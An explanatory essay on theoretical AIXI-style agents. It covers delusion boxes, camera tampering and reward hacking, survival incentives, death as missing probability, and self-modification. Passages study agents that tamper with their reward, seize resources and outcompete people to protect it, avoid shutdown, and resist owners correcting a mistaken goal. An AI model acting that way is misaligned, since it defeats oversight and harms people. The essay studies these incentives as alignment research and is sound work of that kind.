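For the reward-maximiser, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $r$ be the average reward per step it expects without using the box if there is one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the box exists, using it gives a reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least $P$ per step. An agent that leaves the box alone gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, for a value of at most $Pr+(1-P)$. Using the box is therefore better whenever

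$$P>Pr+(1-P),\quad\text{that is,}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the calculation favours honest work. It assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in every world without a box, and that a failed attempt to use a box earns nothing. If honest work earns $r$ whether or not there is a box, the threshold falls to $P>r$.

| Average honest reward $r$ | Ring and Orseau's threshold for $P$ | Threshold if honest work earns $r$ in every world |
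|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The agent may also lose nothing if an attempt fails, since it can send a program to the box and carry on working in the same step. In that case, any positive probability of success is enough. If failure could reduce its reward, an agent with a high honest reward needs more confidence before it tries, but some level of confidence is enough as long as its honest reward stays below the maximum.

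The goal-seeker values success less the longer it takes. If it can fake success with the box in two steps and honest work takes five, the box is worth at least $P\times 2^{-2}$ and honest work is worth $2^{-5}$, so it uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/8. The prediction-seeker makes fewer mistakes in a simple world than in a complicated one, and a constant signal from the box is as simple as possible. Both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-maximiser only has to change the reward and can still see everything else, which matters once something in the world can damage it.

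The knowledge-seeker's utility is minus the total prior probability of the worlds that still fit its history. Suppose it already knows there is a box, and eight worlds remain, each with a prior probability of 1/16, that differ in whether each of three closed cupboards is full or empty. If the agent uses the box to write its own observations, all eight worlds remain and its utility stays at −1/2. If it opens the cupboards, only one world remains and its utility rises to −1/16. The agent may use the box occasionally, for example to find out how the box works, but constant use would stop it from learning. Strictly, this result covers only the all-knowing version of the agent.

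Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But a knowledge-seeking robot has no reason to clean the floor, for example. Hibbard (2011) objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that designers need a remedy that works with the many other goals they might want to give an agent.

Hibbard also notes that the arguments behind these "statements" are not complete proofs. The main gap is how the agent comes to believe in the box. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough for $P$ to be as high as the argument needs.

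### A magic box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Eleven years later, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) published an argument about how an agent would discover such a shortcut, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never separate those observations from what they refer to. Michael Cohen explains the reasoning in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

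Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. This assumption removes all the problems of measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- The display hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
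- The camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as the camera has a clear view, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so more data of the same kind can't shift the agent's relative confidence in them from its prior. But the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the display hypothesis. No observation could refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because every reward arrives through the camera. From then on, the agent plans to control what the camera sees, and the paper serves as a crude delusion box.

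The argument uses six assumptions.

| Assumption | Step that needs it |
|---|---|
| A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | The agent considers the camera hypothesis as well as the display hypothesis |
| An advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | It runs a test if the expected gain exceeds the cost |
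| It probably has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | The camera hypothesis is probable enough to be worth testing |
| A test is possible, and cheap according to both hypotheses | It runs this test and learns that the camera determines its reward |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions | Some plan gives the agent lasting control of the camera |
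| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible | People fail to stop the plan |

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds of each game working out what earns reward. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, unless their designers deliberately prevent this.

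The agent may lose little by running the test, whichever hypothesis is true. If the display hypothesis is true, covering the camera doesn't change the reward, and the agent loses only the time it could have spent improving the world. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can get a high reward during the test by writing a high number on the paper. The main danger for the agent is that somebody sees what it is doing and switches it off.

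Designers could try to teach the agent that rewards from a covered camera don't count by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. But a revised camera hypothesis, on which the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, also fits the new data. Cohen told Hear This Idea that enough such additions might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and that he would like people to study whether this works.

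### From controlling the camera to competing with people

A robot that tapes a picture of a 1 to its camera has not secured much reward, because its owner can remove the picture. Cohen argues that for an agent that plans far ahead, small-scale tampering that people would notice is therefore a poor strategy, and the best plan is one that nobody can interrupt. An interviewer suggested that the agent might just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that this would also fail if people shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would still need to stop them.

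In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain why the agent would never have enough protection. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. If the agent already has a chance of $1-10^{-6}$ of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years, a plan that raises the chance to $1-10^{-7}$ still has a higher expected return. Unless the designers have made energy use count against the reward, the agent has no reason to stop adding protection. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and if the agent can outcompete them for it, it will leave them none.

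An agent could have a motive to gain power under either hypothesis. Even if it were certain of the display hypothesis, it might seize resources to make sure that the number on the box stayed high. In the example, that would be good by definition, because the number measures how good the world is. If the reward were instead a person's reported satisfaction, an agent that cared about the satisfaction itself would have a reason not to take over, since the person would object, but an agent that cared only about the report would lack that reason.

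Using other AI systems as guards may not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also maximise reward, a more advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever if they don't interfere, and they would have no reason to refuse. The argument assumes that the guards would believe the offer and care about rewards that far in the future.

Cohen and colleagues' conclusion about competition with people is much less secure than their conclusion about what the agent would want. The structure of the example ensures that no observation can refute the camera hypothesis. But the claim that an agent could take lasting control is a judgement about technology. The example doesn't model energy, defences or human responses, and the lack of an argument that lasting control is impossible is weak evidence that a particular agent could achieve it.

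Turner's objection that a trained network need not value reward applies to an earlier step in the argument. Cohen replies that, except in narrow tasks, an agent can't collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He adds that the agent playing unfamiliar video games has to treat the score as information about its goal. This example shows that a competent agent must pay attention to the score, but not that it would want a forged one. People also use the score to learn what counts as success in an unfamiliar game, and most don't then want to edit the display. Training determines whether an agent resembles these players or the ideal reward-maximiser.

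### How far the prior can prevent the test

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on the agent's prior and on how far ahead it plans. In a simplified version of the choice, let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, $N$ the number of future steps it cares about, $r$ its average reward from honest work, and $c$ the reward it expects to lose by testing. Suppose that if the camera hypothesis is true, the test lets the agent raise its reward to 1 for all $N$ steps, and that without the test it would continue to work honestly. Testing then pays if

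$$p\,(1-r)\,N>c.$$

With $r=0.9$, a million steps ahead and $p=0.001$, the test is worth up to 100 steps of full reward. In one of Cohen's examples, the agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. The unlikely hypothesis then justifies giving up at most five billionths of one reward, so the agent shouldn't run the test.

An agent whose prior strongly favours the intended reading may therefore never run the test. Cohen accepts that this is likely for a program that only plays chess, because "winning the game gives reward" is a very short hypothesis, while the alternative must describe a planet, a computer on it and a memory cell that records the result. The program would also find the test hard to run, since it can only move pieces. A robot that works among people already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras,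 so the camera hypothesis adds much less complexity.

Under a prior like AIXI's, each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its probability. If the camera hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the display hypothesis, the agent in the calculation above will give up at most about a tenth of one step's reward to run the test. With 40 extra bits, the limit is below a ten-millionth. But doubling the horizon cancels one bit. The protection also depends on the camera never going wrong by accident. If a leaf blows across the lens and the reward changes, the agent gets the result of the test without choosing to run it. That result refutes a display hypothesis that makes no allowance for faults, however strongly the prior favoured it.

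The number of extra bits also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs, which is in effect the programming language used to measure their length. This choice matters little for prediction alone. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant, but that no comparable result can hold for AIXI. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

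Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how bad the choice can be. They take any computable policy $\pi$ and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, the weighted average of all computable worlds. Let $\nu$ be a world that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The new prior mixes the two:

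$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable world still has some weight, so the prior still counts as universal.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so its belief stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$ whatever it observes. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, any other action is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ overall. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 91% confident that deviating from $\pi$ leads to permanent zero reward, and it values deviating at no more than 0.091. It will therefore stay with a policy that earns 0.11 even if another would earn 0.9.

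Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can do worse than a coin toss, predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly. If $\pi$ is a policy that never covers the camera, the agent never runs the test, however well it can plan. Cohen and colleagues' argument must therefore assume that the agent has no strong bias, since this does not follow from ideal rationality. But $\pi$ could equally be a policy that covers the camera at every step, so although the theorem shows that AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior, it does not show that AIXI is safer.

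The same proof works for a narrower prior, under which only a forbidden class of actions leads to permanent zero reward. An agent with this prior could explore everything else freely and would avoid the forbidden actions as long as its permitted options were worth more than $\varepsilon$. Designers might want this, but they would have to write a program that recognises every forbidden action, and there are endless ways to change what a camera sees. An agent that found a way the program didn't cover could still run the test.

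Dogmatic priors have limited effects. The threat of a bad future doesn't influence an agent that cares only about its next reward, and AIXI still predicts sequences successfully. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally in Markov decision processes where it can always get from any state to any other, if it looks further and further ahead over time. An agent that dismissed hypotheses people find reasonable would probably do badly at many ordinary tasks, so developers would have a commercial reason to correct a broad bias, but a narrow bias about cameras might not hurt the agent's performance.

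The usual correction for poor learning is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent will sometimes pick the camera hypothesis and cover the camera, which is the experiment that a biased prior had prevented. Leike and Hutter discuss Lattimore's BayesExp, another exploring agent, whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine defines its prior. It achieves this by taking exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

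### Utilities defined on a world model

Hibbard proposes to take the utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent first learns a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the hidden states in the model:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states, $P(z\mid h,q)$ is its probability given what the agent has done and seen, and $u_q$ is the utility if that sequence occurred.

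In the cleaning room, the robot's history shows that it used the rug, so an accurate model puts the room in the covered state, which has a utility of 0. Using the rug at once therefore earns no utility, and vacuuming is the better policy.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to predicting whether a lamp is on or off, when a coin toss decides its next state every fourth step. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction and can overwrite its own view of the lamp. With a clear view, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it keeps overwriting its view, it has to guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. An agent scored on whether its predictions match its observations would overwrite its view, since it could show itself whatever it had predicted and average 1.

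Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent gets more utility when it estimates the hidden states more accurately, which requires undistorted observations. The paper supports this with the two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. Hibbard also identifies an exception in fully predictable worlds, where an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations and so loses nothing by blinding itself.

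The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the proposal also needs a way to connect the two. The designer supplies a description, which could include text, images or sounds, and the agent's program searches the learned model for the part that fits it. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the program has to find both the person and his health. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in an arbitrary environment, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions.

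This matching step can bring back the ambiguity between the display and the camera. If the description consists of photographs of clean floors, it fits both the floor and the images from the robot's camera. A program that matches the description to the images gives the robot a motive to put a photograph in front of the lens. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, answers the related concern that the method needs an accurate model by pointing out that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, is in danger whatever their goals are. But even if the robot's model were accurate in every detail and included both the floor and the camera image, the description could still pick out the image.

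## When does a universal agent protect its own existence?

A robot that controls its own reward still loses that reward if someone wipes its program. In the first half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent's program can't be wiped, so an agent that sets its own reward with the delusion box can't lose it this way. In the second half, the program is stored inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. At each step, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there.

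### When seeking reward amounts to surviving

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step at which its program is still the original and 0 at every other step. They argue that a reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves in exactly the same way under three conditions:

- The environment can replace the program with only one alternative, the "simpleton", which always takes the same action, makes the box output 0 and never changes itself.
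- The agent can set its reward without losing any other information about the world.
- Both agents know their environment, plan optimally and look equally far ahead.

While the original program is in place, it can make the box output a reward of 1, so an optimal agent always receives 1. Since the simpleton only ever receives 0, the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is intact, which makes it the same as the survival agent's utility. A plan that keeps the program intact for 90 of the next 100 steps is worth 90 to both agents, regardless of what it does to the floor.

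The second half of the argument depends on the simpleton getting no reward. If the environment could install a different program that also set the reward to 1, the agent could lose its original code and still collect full reward, so it would have no reason to resist. An agent may even give up its ability to act in exchange for enough reward. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent is offered an extremely high reward for modifying itself so that it can only ever take a default action, and a utility-maximiser accepts. Such an offer is impossible in Ring and Orseau's special case, because the intact agent already gets the maximum reward and the simpleton gets none.

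The other agents from the delusion-box argument fit the pattern less well. The prediction-seeker needs its program intact to keep feeding itself an easy signal, but it must choose between watching for threats, which brings prediction errors, and blinding itself. The goal-seeker might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker needs an intact program to learn, but it gains no utility from survival unless it also finds something to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker does not reduce to a survival agent.

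### Why a survival agent may stop exploring

A survival agent has some reason to explore, because understanding dangers helps it avoid them. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which the agent stops exploring. It is like a house where the environment deletes a robot's program for one step whenever the robot enters the cellar, then restores it. Once the robot is confident enough of this pattern, it never enters the cellar again, so it won't find out if the cellar later becomes safe or comes to hold something that would permanently protect its program.

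AIXI can stop exploring for the same reason. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a simplified case with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to its giving 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever rises to 102/103. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up.

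An agent that keeps exploring runs the opposite risk. By the paper's main theorem, an agent that eventually acts optimally in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. If the agent has tried something dangerous $n$ times and never tries it again, some computable world matches everything it has seen but would give maximum reward forever after one more attempt. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to make the attempt, and the same reasoning then applies to the next one. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is about 1 in 23,000. Cohen and his co-authors therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop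 exploring.

### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau had to add mortality to the model because AIXI is normally separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but can't be overwritten by anything in the game. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI's mathematics nevertheless contains a form of death.

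Some of the programs in AIXI's prior produce output for a while and then compute forever without producing any more. No general method can identify them in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem, so they stay in the prior. Suppose that programs with a tenth of the remaining weight produce nothing after the robot's next action. The probabilities of all the observations and rewards that could follow then add up to only 0.9. Mathematicians call such a defective probability distribution a semimeasure. After history $h$ and action $a$, the shortfall is

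$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a),$$

where $\xi$ is AIXI's mixture of all its possible worlds and $e$ is the next observation and reward. Martin and colleagues interpret $L$ as the probability that the agent dies at this step. A policy needs a new observation before it can choose another action, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again.

They prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar model of death, which adds a state that the agent can never leave and in which the reward is always 0. The agent enters this state with exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities add up to 1 and every future in which the agent survives is as likely as before. Since the new state's rewards are all 0, every policy also has the same expected return as before. An agent with this prior therefore behaves as though death had a reward of 0, even if its designers never chose a value for death.

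The equivalence also depends on how the agent counts rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that the original infinite-horizon definition ignores all rewards in futures that end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, followed by zeros forever. An agent using the original definition chooses the second action. The one-line rule for AIXI with a fixed lifetime has a similar flaw, since a program that stops before the last step matches no complete sequence and so drops out of the sum. Martin and colleagues use a corrected definition that counts every reward the agent receives before the end, which makes the agent choose the first action.

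### The same rewards, moved down by one

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in an MDP that runs forever, but when some probability is missing, the same change can reverse the agent's choice. This is because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while every other reward shifts.

Suppose the cleaning robot knows its environment, has a discount factor of 0.9 and chooses among three options. Safe work gives a reward of 0.3 at every step. Risky work gives a reward of 0.8, but at each step the robot has a 10% chance of being destroyed before it gets the reward. The robot can also throw itself down the stairs, which destroys it at once. The return $V$ from risky work satisfies $V=0.9\,(0.8+0.9V)$, so $V\approx3.79$.

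| Option | Rewards in [0, 1] | Shifted to [−1, 0], death as missing probability | Shifted to [−1, 0], death as a state whose reward also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work | 3.00 | −7.00 | −7.00 |
| Risky work | 3.79 | −0.95 | −6.21 |
| The stairs | 0 | 0 | −10.00 |

The shift turns the stairs from the worst option into the best. It also increases risky work's lead over safe work from 0.79 to 6.05, because the chance of destruction now raises risky work's return. In the last column, death is an ordinary state whose reward falls from 0 to −1, just as every other reward falls by 1. Every return therefore falls by 10, so the ranking is the same as in the first column.

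Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The second theorem requires strictly negative rewards, because an agent that could earn 0 at every step would be indifferent between living and dying. An agent covered by the first theorem may still take risks. For example, the robot in the table with rewards in [0, 1] chooses the risky work.

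The paper suggests that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a triggering condition. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. The proposal also works only if the agent models its destruction as missing probability. If the programs it considers most likely instead predict that a smashed robot keeps receiving blank observations and a reward of −1, the agent will avoid the stairs.

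### Why survival makes the agent more confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of death using only the steps it survives. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with a normalised copy that differs only in reassigning the probability of death to outcomes in which the agent survives. Each time the agent survives a step that carried some risk, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to its belief in the safe copy. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment over the safe one, and the agent can't observe its own death.

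Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to two worlds, one where risky work destroys it 10% of the time and one where the same work is harmless.

| Steps of risky work survived | Belief in the dangerous world | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the robot is in the dangerous world, its actual chance of dying stays at 10%. The paper proves that for AIXI in a computable environment, the estimated risk of death converges to zero as long as the agent survives, whatever the true risk.

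The robot's probabilities are correct. If a large number of robots were split evenly between the two worlds, 89% of those still running after 20 steps would be in the harmless one. But the robots in the dangerous world get no warning. Suppose safe work now gives a reward of 0.5 per step, for a return of 5. Risky work is worth 3.79 in the dangerous world and 8 in the harmless one, so a robot that considers the two worlds equally likely values it at about 5.9 and chooses it over safe work. Each step it survives then gives it more reason to continue. The same effect weakens the tripwire, since an agent that tries an unreliable way to destroy itself and keeps surviving will conclude that the method doesn't work.

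The overconfidence applies only to risks the agent has taken. In another of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless, and it may keep believing that a jump would kill it. It becomes certain that it will live forever given the actions it takes, but not that it would live forever whatever it did.

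### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) develops an alternative interpretation, in which a program that stops producing output might simply have no further prediction to make. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

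On the ignorance reading, the prior gives the agent only part of the information it needs. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a return of 10 and 0.3 to a return of 4, and leaves 0.1 unassigned. Many ordinary probability distributions are compatible with this, one for each way of assigning the remaining 0.1. The Choquet integral, a form of average for incomplete probabilities, gives the lowest expected return among them, which amounts to assigning the remaining 0.1 to the worst return still possible. If that return is 0, the value is 7.2, and if it is 2, the value is 7.4. The agent picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

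Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, this value equals the value under the death reading for every policy. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. An agent with rewards in [0, 1] therefore still avoids the stairs if its programs stop making predictions there.

Shifting the rewards no longer reverses the agent's preferences. Each candidate distribution is complete, so adding a constant to every reward changes all their expected returns by the same amount, including the lowest. With rewards in [−1, 0], the worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever. The robot's three options then get the values in the last column of the first table, and it no longer seeks death.

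The ignorance reading can make other choices riskier. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Under the death reading, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so under the ignorance reading the agent expects at least 1 per step even after predictions run out. This raises the value of always taking action 2 by 2/3, to 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

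The theorems about growing confidence remain mathematically valid, because they concern the weights of programs and not the value of outcomes. However, the agent becomes sure that its programs will keep making predictions, which does not necessarily mean that it will survive.

Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. In the example with returns of 10 and 4, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3 and the value is 8. Their earlier paper contains some evidence for this approach. In a sequence where every second bit copies the one before it and an adversary chooses the others, the unscaled universal prior may never settle on the right prediction for the copies, while the scaled version does. But this result is about prediction,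 and an agent that used the scaled version would leave out the probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as a risk of death.

### Agents with other utilities

Both readings matter more once the agent's goal is something other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories, where continuity means that events far enough in the future make only a negligible difference to utility. An optimal policy always exists under this condition, but may not exist without it. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ gives a utility of $1-1/t$, the agent should press it eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

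Under the death reading, the designer has to assign a utility to histories that end as well as to those that go on forever, and so explicitly chooses how much the agent values its own survival. For example, a history that ends after the floor is clean could get the same utility as one in which the robot carries on. The designer doesn't have this choice under the ignorance reading, because a history that breaks off automatically gets the lowest utility among its possible continuations.

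In return, the ignorance reading makes values easier to approximate. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, with estimates that never fall, then a program can approximate the best achievable value in the same way. This can fail under the death reading, for instance when some rewards are negative. The value then depends on the probability that a history ends at a particular point. That probability is the difference between two quantities that a program can only approximate from below, so the estimates may fall as well as rise.

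Wyeth hopes such results will help narrow down which utility functions are reasonable for agents like AIXI, but does not expect it to be easy to write one that is both safe and useful.

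## Would an agent rewrite its own goals?

An agent that can reach its own computer could also overwrite its own program. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such an agent would not change its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found that it holds for only one of the three ways of valuing the future they considered.

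### Two models of self-modification

Both models split each action into something the agent does in the world, $\check a_t$, and a choice about the agent itself. In the first model, the action is $(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})$, where $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. In the second, it is $(\check a_t,u_{t+1})$, where $u_{t+1}$ is the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. To stay the same, the agent picks its current policy or utility function again.

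Learning from experience doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy gives an action for every possible history, so a robot that cleans differently after a month of practice may still be following its original policy. The paper's example of a chess-playing agent shows a clear case of self-modification. The agent types its moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

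The models assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and knows what each change will do. They also assume modification-independence, meaning that two histories that differ only in how the agent has changed itself have the same utility and lead to the same probabilities for the next observation.

### Three ways to value the future

The value such an agent assigns to a future step when planning depends on which utility function scores the step and which policy the agent expects to be following by then. Let $h_k$ be the outward history up to and including step $k$, and let $u_{k+1}$ be the utility function the agent chooses at that step. $E_{\text{same}}$ averages over futures in which the policy under evaluation chooses every action. $E_{\text{new}}$ averages over futures in which each action is chosen by whatever policy the agent has installed by then.

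| Agent | Value at step $t$ | Function that scores step $k$ | Predicts its modified behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $E_{\text{same}}\big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\big]$ | The one it will then have | No |
| Ignorant | $E_{\text{same}}\big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\big]$ | The present one | No |
| Realistic | $E_{\text{new}}\big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\big]$ | The present one | Yes |

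Suppose a robot works for two steps without discounting, and its current utility function scores each step from 0 to 1 by how much dirt it removes. At the first step, it can clean carefully and score 0.4, or clean in a turbo mode that scores 0.7 but burns out part of its controller and leaves it idle afterwards. It can also clean nothing and rewrite its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. At the second step, a working robot can clean carefully for another 0.4 or sit idle for 0. A robot that has rewritten its function gets 1 for either, so suppose it sits idle.

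| First step | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean carefully | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Turbo mode | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 |
| Rewrite the function | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its function, the ignorant robot burns out its controller, and the realistic robot cleans carefully. Only the realistic robot's values for each choice match the amount of dirt that choice removes.

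### The theorem for each agent

A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value from a policy that sets its utility function to 1 at every step. When the utility of a step is at most 1, no policy can exceed this one's value of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the modification. Everitt and colleagues warn that the modified agent could care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, although it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

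An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ in a single self-modification, because it leaves the modification out when it forecasts the future. It therefore has no reason to avoid damaging itself. In the example, it even has a reason to damage itself, because the turbo mode removes more dirt at the first step.

The theorem for the realistic agent formalizes Omohundro's argument. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value, every action its later policies choose is as good, by the original utility function, as the action the first policy would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation. Every observation has a nonzero probability, so the switch would lower the agent's expected utility. Taking the same outward action and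 keeping the first policy would be strictly better, so an optimal agent never makes the switch.

A realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as installing faster code that behaves the same way. A later policy may also behave badly after histories that can't occur. But the theorem covers every optimal policy. An earlier result by Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

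The proof requires that the agent can take any outward action without changing itself. The robot in the example cannot do this, because the turbo mode always burns out its controller. If the turbo mode removed 0.9 units of dirt instead of 0.7, the realistic robot would choose it, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. Everitt and colleagues argue that their result extends to agents with fewer ways to modify themselves, but this holds only if the agent can refuse any modification and still take the outward actions it wants.

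The theorem also protects only the utility function, not its inputs. A realistic chess agent whose utility is its latest reward won't rewrite that function, because its future self would then win fewer games. But it might alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move. Judging the future by the present utility function therefore doesn't fully prevent reward tampering.

### Protecting a mistaken goal

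A realistic agent protects its current utility function even if the designers got it wrong. Suppose the one-room robot's utility is its sensor reading, and its owner wants to replace this with the true reward. If the robot keeps its current function, it will pull the rug over the dirt for a return of 9, whereas after the correction it would vacuum, for a return of only 8.18 as measured by the sensor. A realistic robot would therefore give up any amount of return less than 0.82 to stop the correction.

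The formal model has no owner, and only the agent can change its function. But the realistic value depends on how the future agent behaves, not on who changed it, so the robot has the same reason to prevent the owner's edit as to avoid making that edit itself. A corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, therefore needs something beyond the realistic rule.

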